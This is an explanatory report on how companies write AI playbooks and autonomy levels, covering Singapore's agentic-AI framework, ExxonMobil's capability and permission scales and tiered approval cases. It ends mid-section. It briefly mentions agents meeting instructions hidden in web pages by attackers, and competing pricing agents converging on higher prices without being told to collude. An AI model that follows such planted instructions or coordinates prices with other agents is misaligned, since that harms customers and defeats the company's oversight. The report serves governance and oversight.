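# Playbooks and autonomy frameworks for AI inside companies: what they specify and whether they work

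## What are AI playbooks and autonomy frameworks?

An AI playbook is a company's written procedure for choosing, approving, running and stopping uses of AI, including each department's role. An autonomy framework is the part of the playbook that sets how much an AI system may do without a person's approval. Companies need these documents once their AI systems go beyond answering questions and start sending messages, changing records and paying out money.

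Suppose a shop's customer-support system can issue refunds, and a customer writes that a $60 parcel never arrived. The system looks up the order and checks the courier's tracking record. Is it allowed to send the money on its own, or must an employee approve the refund first? And who in the company decided that? It could have been the head of support, who wants complaints closed, the finance department, which bears the loss, or the engineer who happened to connect the refund tool. If the shop never wrote down a rule, the software's settings determine the answer, and quite possibly nobody there knows what it is.

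The problem grows when a company adds a second system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a support agent that grants refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does what its team wanted, so the disagreement is really between the two departments, and they would do better to settle it before the software runs.

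### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, using software tools, to reach a goal that a person has set. IMDA says there is no consensus definition, but its working description is similar. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines agents more broadly, so an agent's user can be another agent. The narrower definition is more useful for a company's rules because someone has to be accountable for the goal.

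An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow it to take. Autonomy is a separate property, the extent to which the agent decides and acts without a person. Capping the shop's refund tool at $100 would shrink the agent's action space. Requiring an employee to confirm every refund would still let the agent make the same payments, but would reduce its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an extreme case in which an agent has a great deal of autonomy but can do almost nothing, because it runs all day in the background without supervision and its only tool is a calculator.

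The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each step, and a weak one to run alone on a simple task. Autonomy frameworks rest on this premise, because a company would have little to decide if more capable systems necessarily acted more independently. However, the action space of some products is harder to specify than the definition suggests. IMDA points to "computer use" agents, which operate a computer and browser as a person would, so no short list of tools describes what they can do.

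Human approval means a person's explicit yes before an action takes effect. A checkpoint is a defined point in a workflow where the system must stop for that approval. An audit the following week is useful, but it isn't approval because the refund has already gone out. The deployer is the company that puts the system to use, as distinct from whoever built it. Our shop is a deployer even if it bought the whole support system from a vendor.

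In this report, a playbook is a document that people inside one company must follow. Consultancies also use the word for general guides for any reader, such as McKinsey's playbook on agentic AI for technology leaders.

### Principles and acceptable-use policies do a different job

Many companies already have a statement of AI principles, which typically commits them to fairness, transparency and accountability. In the refund case, an employee couldn't tell from such a statement whether a $300 refund needs a supervisor. IMDA holds that the familiar principles still apply to agents but "need to be translated in practice". In a playbook, a company translates them into sums of money, named tools and job titles.

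An acceptable-use policy is more specific, but its rules are for employees. It covers which AI products they may use, what company data they may enter and when they must check the output. An autonomy framework sets rules for what the AI system itself may do while employees are busy with something else. The two overlap when an agent works on one employee's behalf. With a coding assistant, for example, the company needs rules both for the programmer who starts it and for what it may run on the programmer's machine.

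### Older sources of the idea

Companies limited what employees could do without approval long before they used AI. A schedule of delegated authority, for example, is a table showing how much money each role can commit. A team leader might be able to commit $5,000 and a department head $100,000, with anything larger going to the chief executive or the board. An autonomy framework in effect adds a row to this table for AI.

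IMDA keeps a familiar rule of delegation, that employees should not be able to give an agent access they lack themselves. It also says the company should record what it delegated. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, closely follows the traditional pattern of delegation. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital credential. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits that apply and the most the agent may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin.

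An AI agent needs an hourly or daily limit as well as the per-transaction limit a human signatory would have, because it can process far more transactions. A clerk who can refund up to $50 without approval might handle a few dozen complaints a day. An agent with the same limit could issue a thousand $50 refunds, $50,000 in all, before anyone checked the log.

A second template came from banks, which have long relied on statistical models to score loans and price risk. Model risk management means keeping an inventory of those models and having them tested by people who didn't build them. The Federal Reserve set out its expectations for this in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April with two other federal bank regulators, replaced that letter. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to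 banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The revised guidance seems not to cover agents. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, it explicitly does not apply to generative or agentic AI. KPMG (2026) noted that the agencies plan a request for information on AI models, including agentic ones, which fits that reading. So a bank can borrow the guidance's methods, such as keeping an inventory and testing independently, for its refund agent, but it can't rely on the guidance for rules about that agent.

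The idea of degrees of automation comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. For the near term, they advised adding modest computer aids and leaving the higher-level planning and decisions to people. People usually trace the numbered scales in today's autonomy frameworks to this report. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), which designers can automate to different degrees.

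In the same field, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The description also fits an employee who spends the afternoon clicking "approve" on refunds.

### Singapore's framework and the other public templates

A company writing a playbook today can start from a public template. The main one for agents is the Singapore framework. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced version 1.0 at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, claims in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that it is the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents. The Singapore framework builds on a more general AI framework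 from 2020.

IMDA groups its recommendations under four dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The company picks suitable tasks and limits the agent's tools, data and autonomy at the planning stage.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. The company allocates responsibilities, sets checkpoints and audits whether the people giving approval still pay attention.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. This covers limits in the software, testing before launch, gradual release and monitoring afterwards.
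4. Enable end-user responsibility. The people who use the agent learn what it can do, how it tends to fail and whom to contact.

If monitoring turns up something odd, IMDA wants the company to return to the risk assessment and tighten the limits.

IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The new version adds guidance on risks that arise when several agents interact, choosing between kinds of control, and procedures for managing changes to a running system. It also includes case studies from companies including the bank OCBC, the drug maker MSD, Tencent and Workday. The case studies are useful for seeing how the rules are applied, but they are weak evidence that the rules work, because IMDA invites organisations to submit their own experiences and several of the contributors sell the kind of system they describe.

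Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's briefing, describes compliance with the framework as voluntary but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that Teo said at the launch it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection law still applied and companies had to assign roles and responsibilities internally. The customer with the missing parcel therefore keeps her consumer rights whether or not the shop has a playbook.

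The text will probably change again. In October, Singapore's government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous systems (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A week later, it released a starter kit for checking the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). In November, a minister told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards for agents was continuing (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

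Three other templates come up often. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for a company's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) covers agents specifically, and IMDA cites it for the distinction between action space and autonomy. The NIST framework and the ISO standard cover all kinds of AI systems, so a shop that adopts either still has to write its own refund rule.

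### What a full playbook contains

No standard specifies what an AI playbook must contain. IMDA's recommendations and the older practices add up to thirteen items, which a small company might fit on a few pages.

1. A register of every agent in use, each with its own identity in the company's systems and a person or department answerable for it. IMDA recommends one central system for this, because companies otherwise lose track of how many agents they have.
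2. The permitted uses, and the uses the company rules out. IMDA's illustration gives this decision to board members, executives and department heads.
3. A risk assessment for each use. IMDA separates what makes a mistake costly, such as sensitive data or poor reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action, at what cost, and before it does harm), from what makes a mistake likely, such as a complicated task or loose instructions.
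4. The action space, cut to the minimum the task needs. The refund agent has to read orders and return money to the original card. It has no business editing customers' bank details.
5. The autonomy level for each kind of action, meaning its step on a scale that runs from a person doing or approving everything to the system acting alone. One agent can read orders freely and still need approval to pay.
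6. The checkpoints and the form approval takes: who approves, what they see and whether they can edit the proposal. IMDA suggests short requests that make the risk plain, written reasons for high-risk decisions, and refusal by default when no approver is available.
7. The part each team plays in building, securing, using and answering for the agent, along with the obligations that contracts place on vendors.
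8. The way the company enforces each limit. "Never refund more than $100", typed into the agent's instructions, is a prompt-level rule, which the agent may misread, forget or ignore. A payment system that rejects anything over $100 is a system-level control, a limit that software outside the model enforces. IMDA prefers the latter, especially for higher-risk actions.
9. Tests before launch and a staged release. The tests should cover whether the agent stops for approval when it should, as well as whether it finishes the task. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers.
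10. Logs, alerts and a way to stop the agent, with a plan for doing the work by hand in the meantime. IMDA warns that staff may lose the skills such a plan depends on.
11. A check on the people who approve. IMDA suggests tracking response times and the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean that reviewers have stopped reading. It can also mean that the agent is good, so someone has to look at a sample of the decisions.
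12. The events that reopen a decision, such as a new model, a new tool, an incident or a change in the law. An expiry date catches the cases where nothing obvious has happened.
13. Information and training for users. Workday, which sells software for finance and human resources, gives users of its own agents factsheets on what each agent can and cannot do.

The shop's central entry might allow the agent to read any order and refund up to $100 to the original card without asking, to a total of $2,000 a day. A support supervisor must approve anything beyond either limit, and the payment system enforces both. The head of support is responsible for the agent, finance has agreed to the limits, and the permission expires after six months unless both renew it. These figures are invented, and a real shop would have to work out its own.

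## How do the frameworks divide autonomy into levels?

The shop wrote its refund agent's limits in dollars. A company with forty agents will probably want a shorter entry for each one in its register, and many autonomy frameworks offer a number, usually from 1 to 5. This numbering comes largely from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, credits that scale with giving carmakers, insurers and regulators a shared vocabulary. At Level 2, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road.

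Jim Reavis, who heads an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, would like something similar for AI agents. For now, several competing scales grade different things, and the same number can stand for very different permissions.

### Levels named for the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades an agent by what is left for its user to do. To isolate autonomy, the essay holds everything else fixed in a worked example. The model, the tools, the computer and the request stay the same, and the request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

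1. Operator. The user plans the work and the agent helps on demand. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries, and it summarises a report at the click of a button. It takes no action without the user's call or approval.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's work at any point.
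3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user about preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver. The agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval.
5. Observer. The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

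As of June 2025, the essay placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3, the coding agent Devin at level 4 and some research systems at level 5. According to the essay, level 5 may be justified mainly where the agent works in a closed environment or where a person's intervention would make the result worse.

"Approver" is a slightly misleading name for the user's role at level 4, because the user approves far less there than at level 1. At level 1 the agent does nothing without the user, while at level 4 it might contact the user only once in an afternoon. A register entry that reads "human approves" could describe either level.

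The essay describes the levels and mentions the kinds of work that suit them. For example, it recommends level 1 for high-stakes work that needs a lot of expertise. It doesn't give companies a procedure for picking a level.

### ExxonMobil separates capability from permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make that missing procedure their main complaint in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which had already run a review process for AI projects for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers. They write that the process worked for older kinds of AI but lacked a clear definition of an agent and a structured way to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

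One framework uses two scales for agents. The first, from C1 to C5, grades what a system is capable of, and the second, from A1 to A5, grades what the company allows it to do. The scales are separate because an agent, like an employee, may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first.

A C1 system perceives things or does simple reasoning on request, as a vision model does when it labels objects. A C2 system reasons well enough to advise people. In market forecasting, a statistical model that extends past trends is C1, but an agent that runs this model and weighs the result against market sentiment and internal business knowledge is C2. A C3 agent plans, uses tools and completes a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a particular dataset. A C4 agent can start from a goal, such as producing a market analysis report, and work out the tasks for itself. A C5 agent could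 run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting over long periods. The examples are an unmanned factory and a self-running supply chain. Zheng and colleagues say it is debatable how many of today's systems reach C5.

The permission levels have informal names that describe the human's part:

- A1, "hands on". The agent carries out one bounded task when a person calls it, and that person corrects any mistake.
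- A2, "instructions on". The agent analyses and recommends. People carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on". The agent carries out a multi-step workflow under supervision. Its actions need human approval, unless someone can reverse them or the company has another way to limit the damage.
- A4, "mind on". People set the goal, the success criteria and the constraints. They don't approve individual steps, even when a step is irreversible.
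- A5, "mind off". People authorise policies in advance, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

An A2 agent can only make recommendations, even though an A1 agent can execute a small task. The agent's influence on human decisions grows from A1 to A2, but its freedom to act only starts growing at A3.

The largest step is probably from A3 to A4. At A3, a supervisor can catch a bad action while the agent works, but at A4 the company depends on having specified the goal and constraints correctly beforehand, so failures tend to come from the design. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. They also warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. A company can undo a coding agent's change to its source-control system, but not a command already sent to a chemical process.

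To choose a level, reviewers first rate the system's capability. This rating limits the system's permission level, so a C4 system can receive A4 at most. If the company wouldn't accept the risk at that level, reviewers go down one level at a time until it would. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system before deploying it.

One advantage of this procedure is that upgrading a model doesn't automatically increase its permission. If the vendor upgrades a system from C3 to C4, the ceiling rises, but an A2 system remains at A2 until someone reconsiders the risk. After something goes wrong, a company can also lower the permission without reassessing the system's capability.

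The framework's weak point is its question about acceptable risk, and the choice of level depends almost entirely on the answer. ExxonMobil answers it with questionnaires it already had, and Zheng and colleagues advise other companies to use their own or create some. A company that adopts the ten levels without a good way to assess risk would still be guessing which level to choose.

### The data-repair system and the oilfield adviser

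ExxonMobil's first example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in live sensor data from drilling. A supervisor agent receives a request in ordinary language and passes the work to four specialist agents. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the supervisor has one agent locate the gap and another read the logs for the cause, then triggers a job to fill in the missing data. The system is rated C4 because it breaks a goal into tasks and coordinates several agents to reach it. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor and adapt itself.

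ExxonMobil keeps the system at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste a lot of computing power. So a person monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can intervene.

The paper calls A2, where the system would only recommend repairs, a viable alternative for the company. A3 was acceptable because people can check the output against the true data, each specialist agent reasons over only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. The software also passes the user's identity to each tool, limits how often an agent can repeat a loop, and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter.

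Zheng and colleagues count the repairs as reversible, but they also warn that data quality can drop without anyone noticing. Someone has to notice a bad repair before reversing it, and by then other teams may have used the data. The case for A3 therefore depends on the checks against the true data at least as much as on the ability to undo a repair.

The second system advises engineers on oil and gas wells. The engineers have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year, including job logs, inspection records and drawings. The system searches databases and operating procedures, reads drawings, looks for signs of failure and calculates equipment sizes. It is rated C3, "with emerging characteristics of C4". It chooses tools and plans its analysis, but its supervisor agent doesn't build a plan from an open-ended goal. Instead, it sends each question to a single specialist along an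 established route.

ExxonMobil allows this system only A2, meaning the system recommends and the engineers decide and act. Its circumstances are nearly the opposite of the data system's. There is no independent ground truth for checking its answers, and the right interpretation often depends on an engineer's unwritten experience. The consequences are also largely irreversible, because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. The company might later raise particular subtasks to A3 if they are reversible and software can verify the results.

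According to Zheng and colleagues, the advantage of A2 is that a failure produces a flawed recommendation, which a reviewer can catch. This protection depends on the reviewer catching the flaw, and the lack of a ground truth makes the engineer's check harder too. A2 therefore gives less protection in the kind of case where the company chose it. Limiting the system to advice still seems right here, but it shouldn't count as a solution to the problem.

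Both systems are one level below their ceilings, which the paper describes as a result of these two cases and not a general rule. The paper concludes that the deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but it reports no outcome data, such as counts of bad repairs or wrong recommendations, and no comparison with how ExxonMobil made these decisions before. The evidence is the company's own account of its reasoning, which is useful to anyone who has to write a similar justification but doesn't show whether the chosen levels were right.

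### Singapore's two axes

IMDA also uses two dimensions, action space and autonomy, which differ from ExxonMobil's. Both describe how the company has set up the agent, rather than what the underlying model could do if the company let it.

An agent's place on the action-space axis depends on which systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. An agent confined to a sandbox (an isolated test environment) is at the low end, and one that can reach outside services is at the high end. Autonomy depends partly on the agent's instructions, since an agent that follows a detailed procedure has less to decide than one told to use its own judgement. It also depends on human involvement. IMDA adapts the user-role levels into four degrees of involvement, in which the human approves every action, approves the significant steps while working alongside the agent, approves only the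 critical ones, or observes.

IMDA illustrates the axes with a software engineering agent in four versions:

- With little autonomy and a small action space, it can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one.
- With more autonomy and a small action space, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it can't change anything.
- With little autonomy and a large action space, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.
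- With more autonomy and a large action space, it browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently.

A single scale would have trouble ranking the two middle versions, because one agent reads everything freely while the other can rewrite the files but has to keep asking for permission. Using two axes avoids having to rank them. It also helps with risk assessment, because IMDA treats a wide action space as a factor in the severity of a mistake and autonomy as a factor in its likelihood. A company worried about the size of a loss should therefore look at the agent's tools first. The axes lack a rule like ExxonMobil's for turning an agent's position into a decision.

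### A scale that only measures

Some scales measure how much work AI does, without setting what it is allowed to do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) how much of its AI research and development is now done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, fully autonomous work. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a broad instruction under a person's supervision.

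Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company worked out these figures from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this measurement and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

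The figures measure shares of past work, not individual systems, so an employee can't use them to find out what a particular agent may do tomorrow. In ExxonMobil's terms, AL4 seems to mix the two scales, since doing most of a task from a broad instruction resembles C4, while working under supervision resembles A3. Anthropic publishes its oversight figures separately. Mint reports that every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents first passes through an automated monitor, which the 26% figure doesn't show.

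A measurement like this is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The same number on different scales

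The table also includes the scale Reavis sketched in January 2026, which he offered for discussion, not as a finished standard. IMDA doesn't number its four degrees of involvement, so they appear beside the user roles they resemble.

| Level | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*: user's role | IMDA: human involvement | Zheng and colleagues: capability (C) | Zheng and colleagues: permission (A) | Reavis: autonomy | Anthropic: share of research (AL) |
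|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | None | AI informs, people act | No AI involvement |
| 1 | Operator | Approves every action | Perception, simple reasoning | One bounded task when called | Acts after approval of each action | Less than collaboration |
| 2 | Collaborator | Approves significant steps, can take over | Advises people | Recommends only | Executes a plan that a person approved | Less than collaboration |
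| 3 | Consultant | As for level 2 | Completes defined tasks | Acts under supervision | Acts alone within set boundaries | AI collaborates under close direction |
| 4 | Approver | Approves critical steps only | Completes open-ended goals | Pursues a goal, nobody approves steps | Acts broadly, people watch for anomalies | AI leads, a person supervises |
| 5 | Observer | Observes | Runs whole operations | Decides within authorised policies | Sets its own goals | Fully autonomous |

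A level 2 agent can only make recommendations on ExxonMobil's permission scale, but on Reavis's scale it can make dozens of changes once someone has approved the overall plan. A manager who reads "level 2" with the wrong scale in mind could seriously misjudge what an agent is allowed to do.

Confusing the scales is more dangerous at Level 4. A user in the approver role still signs off on consequential actions, but at ExxonMobil's A4 nobody approves individual steps and the agent may take irreversible actions. A company that took the number 4 from the user-role scale and applied ExxonMobil's definition would remove approval from the actions that most need it. The frameworks also disagree about Level 5. An A5 agent follows policies that people have authorised, while a Level 5 agent in Reavis's sketch sets its own goals, and he considers that level inappropriate for any company today.

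The shop's refund agent can issue refunds of up to $100 on its own and needs a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Reavis would put it at Level 3, since he gives a spending limit as an example of a boundary. On the user-role scale it looks like level 4, because the supervisor hears only about refunds above $100. On ExxonMobil's scale it could be A3 if someone supervises the small refunds and finance accepts the daily cap as a way to limit the damage, or A4 if nobody watches them. Because the same agent can get a different level on each scale, a buyer offered a "Level 3 agent" has to ask which scale the vendor is using.

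### Does one number hide too much?

An autonomy level describes only part of an agent, even when everyone uses the same scale. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents along five dimensions: autonomy, how an agent interacts with its environment, how it learns, how it pursues goals, and whether it stays consistent over time. Reavis accepts that his own scale has a similar limit, since Level 3 autonomy over small, reversible actions is much less risky than Level 3 autonomy over financial transactions.

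Shajari (2026) states the objection mathematically in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. For two grants of authority A and B, A ⪯ B means that A is no more permissive than B on any dimension the company governs. This relation is a partial order, so it can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose grant A lets an agent refund up to $100 without approval, and grant B lets it refund up to $1,000 with approval each time. A is more permissive about approval and B is more permissive about the amount, so neither A ⪯ B nor B ⪯ A holds. The levels on a five-level scale are always ordered, so the scale would wrongly rank one grant above the other or treat them as equal.

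Shajari tested the accompanying software only in a trading simulation, but the point about ordering doesn't depend on that test and seems correct.

The best reply is that a level was never meant to describe a system completely. ExxonMobil's reviewers include lawyers and risk specialists as well as engineers, and Zheng and colleagues worry that they would ignore or misapply anything too complicated. Reviewers can use a single number to judge roughly how much scrutiny a system needs, and find the details in the risk assessment. A company can also give different actions different levels, as the shop does when it lets the agent read orders freely but restricts its payments. The objection therefore applies only to a register that records "A3" without the agent's tools, spending limits and approval rules.

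A level can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that a company has tested under certain assumptions about how much prices move. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the company should cut the agent's limits or require approval for trades. ExxonMobil's framework allows such a step down, but someone has to notice that it is needed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that outside bodies issue certificates stating an agent's maximum level. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it.

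### Would two reviewers choose the same level?

Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach the same conclusion about similar systems, but they leave testing this to future work. Their own examples suggest that reviewers would disagree, since the oilfield adviser shows some signs of C4 and the data-repair system could have been rated A2 or A3.

The step-down procedure makes some of these disagreements harmless. Suppose one reviewer rates the oilfield adviser C3 and another rates it C4. They start from different ceilings, but if both refuse to let it act on physical equipment, they arrive at A2. Disagreement about acceptable risk is more serious because it changes the result directly, and a clearer definition of C3 won't help.

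Testing might be a more consistent way to assign levels than judgement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation", which classifies an agent by how much help it needs from a user to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. Evaluators first run the agent without help, and if it reaches that rate, they classify it as level 5. If it falls short, the user gives approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the target.

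This test would give reviewers something to count, but it fits poorly with the essay's claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent could fail the first round because its designers made it stop for approval, or because it isn't very good. Either agent would get a lower level, but only the one designed to stop has a control that the company could rely on. The test is probably better evidence of how much autonomy an agent can handle than of how much it is permitted.

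Reavis also leaves open how an auditor would verify that a system operates at its claimed level. As a simple first step, two reviewers could rate the same twenty proposals separately and compare their answers. This would show whether reviewers often disagree about A3 and A4 before anyone relies on the labels.

### When several agents work together

Zheng and colleagues rate a system of agents as a whole, because it can reach a higher level than any single agent in it. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, each specialist agent is only C3, but together they pursue a goal across several stages, which is C4. A company that reviewed the agents one at a time would have set the ceiling at A3 without considering what they could do together.

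On the user-role scale, an agent's user can also be another agent. If one agent prepares refunds and a second approves the large ones, the first fits level 4 because it has an approver, even though no person has approved anything. A playbook that borrows these levels should state where the approver must be human.

A company can rate the whole system when it controls all of it, but the rating may still miss some behaviour. IMDA warns that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents interact, and that testing the agents individually can't predict all of the resulting behaviour. Rating the system is even harder when the agents belong to different companies. In IMDA's example, pricing agents at competing firms observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being instructed to collude. Each firm could have assigned its own agent a sensible level, but none would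 have had the access to test the agents together.

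## How does a firm decide which actions need human approval?

An autonomy level sets how freely an agent may work, but the company still has to decide which actions need human approval. To do this, it lists the actions the agent can take, scores each one for risk, groups them into tiers whose actions are treated alike, and adds an approval step to the tiers that need one.

IMDA's most detailed example of this comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for back-office work. Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the software behind its IT help desk, with one of its own agents. The agent reads every IT request from staff, then resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

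### Listing and scoring the actions

The list has to be detailed enough to separate actions with different risks. If the shop from the earlier examples lists "refunds" as one item, it will treat a refund to the original card and a refund to a new card alike. A thief who has broken into a customer's account would ask for a refund to a new card, so the shop should list those refunds separately.

To judge severity, IMDA suggests looking at how much error the line of work can tolerate, how many business processes depend on the agent, and which data and outside systems it can reach. Access to outside systems also makes mistakes more likely. For example, an agent that reads web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there. IMDA also considers a vendor's agent riskier if the company can't see much of what the agent does.

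Whether an action can be reversed often depends on other people. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which IMDA cites for its checkpoints, classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. It classes actions through another company's software as conditionally reversible, because that company may not allow a correction. A reversal can also come too late. An administrator can undo a password reset in a minute, but if the agent reset the password for an impostor, the impostor may already have copied the files.

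A company can sometimes make an action reversible. The shop could hold each refund for a day before sending the money, or have the agent archive old customer records instead of deleting them. Either change may be cheaper than paying someone to approve every case.

Dayos's question about review is easy to skip, but an approval step is of little use if the reviewer lacks the time or expertise to judge the request. If an action is dangerous and nobody can review it properly, the company has to reduce the action's scope or bar the agent from taking it.

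None of the three questions is about how often the agent is wrong. That's understandable before launch, when the agent has no track record, but it means the firm bases its first set of tiers almost entirely on judgement about consequences.

### Dayos's three tiers

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
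| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who filed the ticket, not an engineer, confirms it or pushes back until the problem is solved. This is a sensible way to check that a password works, but a weak check on whether the employee should have access to a folder, because the employee is the one who asked for it.

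Dayos puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission modifications in Tier 3, but the two must sometimes be nearly the same. Dayos presumably has a rule that separates routine access from risky access, but IMDA's account doesn't include it. The account also treats Tier 1 errors as harmless because someone can correct them. But the audits take place every two weeks and cover only a sample, so a wrong grant of access could stand for nearly two weeks, or longer if it isn't in the sample.

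For Tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the likely cause and a proposed fix, so the engineer reviews a short diagnosis instead of starting from scratch. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once it has tested better safeguards, such as having several agents verify each other's work.

The percentages count tickets, so they measure how much work the agent takes on, not how much risk. They also come from the company selling the platform. Dayos (2026) announced the case study in a press release that prices the entry-level version at $60,000 a year. A later announcement in Vietnam Investment Review, *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement*, instead says the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously, which would be only 36% of all tickets if Tier 1 makes up 60% of them. One of the two descriptions may be loosely worded.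 Neither includes an error rate, so the case is a good illustration of how to sort actions but not evidence that Dayos sorted them correctly.

### OCBC's agents draft but never decide

A company can also set one limit for a whole workflow. Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, must establish where a wealthy client's money came from before it opens an account. Its AI agents read tax filings, annual reports and property documents and draft a "source of wealth" memo. According to IMDA, the agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, perform only narrow tasks such as extraction and checking, and can't make credit, onboarding or risk decisions.

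Bank of Singapore (2025) reported that the tool cut the time to write a memo from ten days to one hour. A relationship manager reviews and refines the draft, then submits it to an internal review team. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* confirms that the managers and compliance staff keep final approval.

IMDA lists "no self-initiation of actions" among the tool's limits, while the bank's own description says the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks" such as finding gaps in the data (OCBC, 2026). Both could be true, because the relationship manager starts the workflow by uploading the documents and the agent then chooses its own steps. A playbook should state which kind of initiation it forbids, because an employee could draw opposite conclusions from the two descriptions.

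The draft-only rule is easy to explain and enforce, since the agent has no tool for opening an account. But managers used to read hundreds of pages for each report, and someone who reads only the finished memo may not notice what it leaves out. OCBC also uses its newer agents earlier in the process. Its HELIOS platform, launched in July 2026, completes much of the background check before a manager approaches the prospective client, and the bank plans to use it to generate sales leads. People still decide whether to accept a client, but they may never review someone the platform didn't put forward.

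### Four kinds of checkpoint

IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of point in an agent's work:

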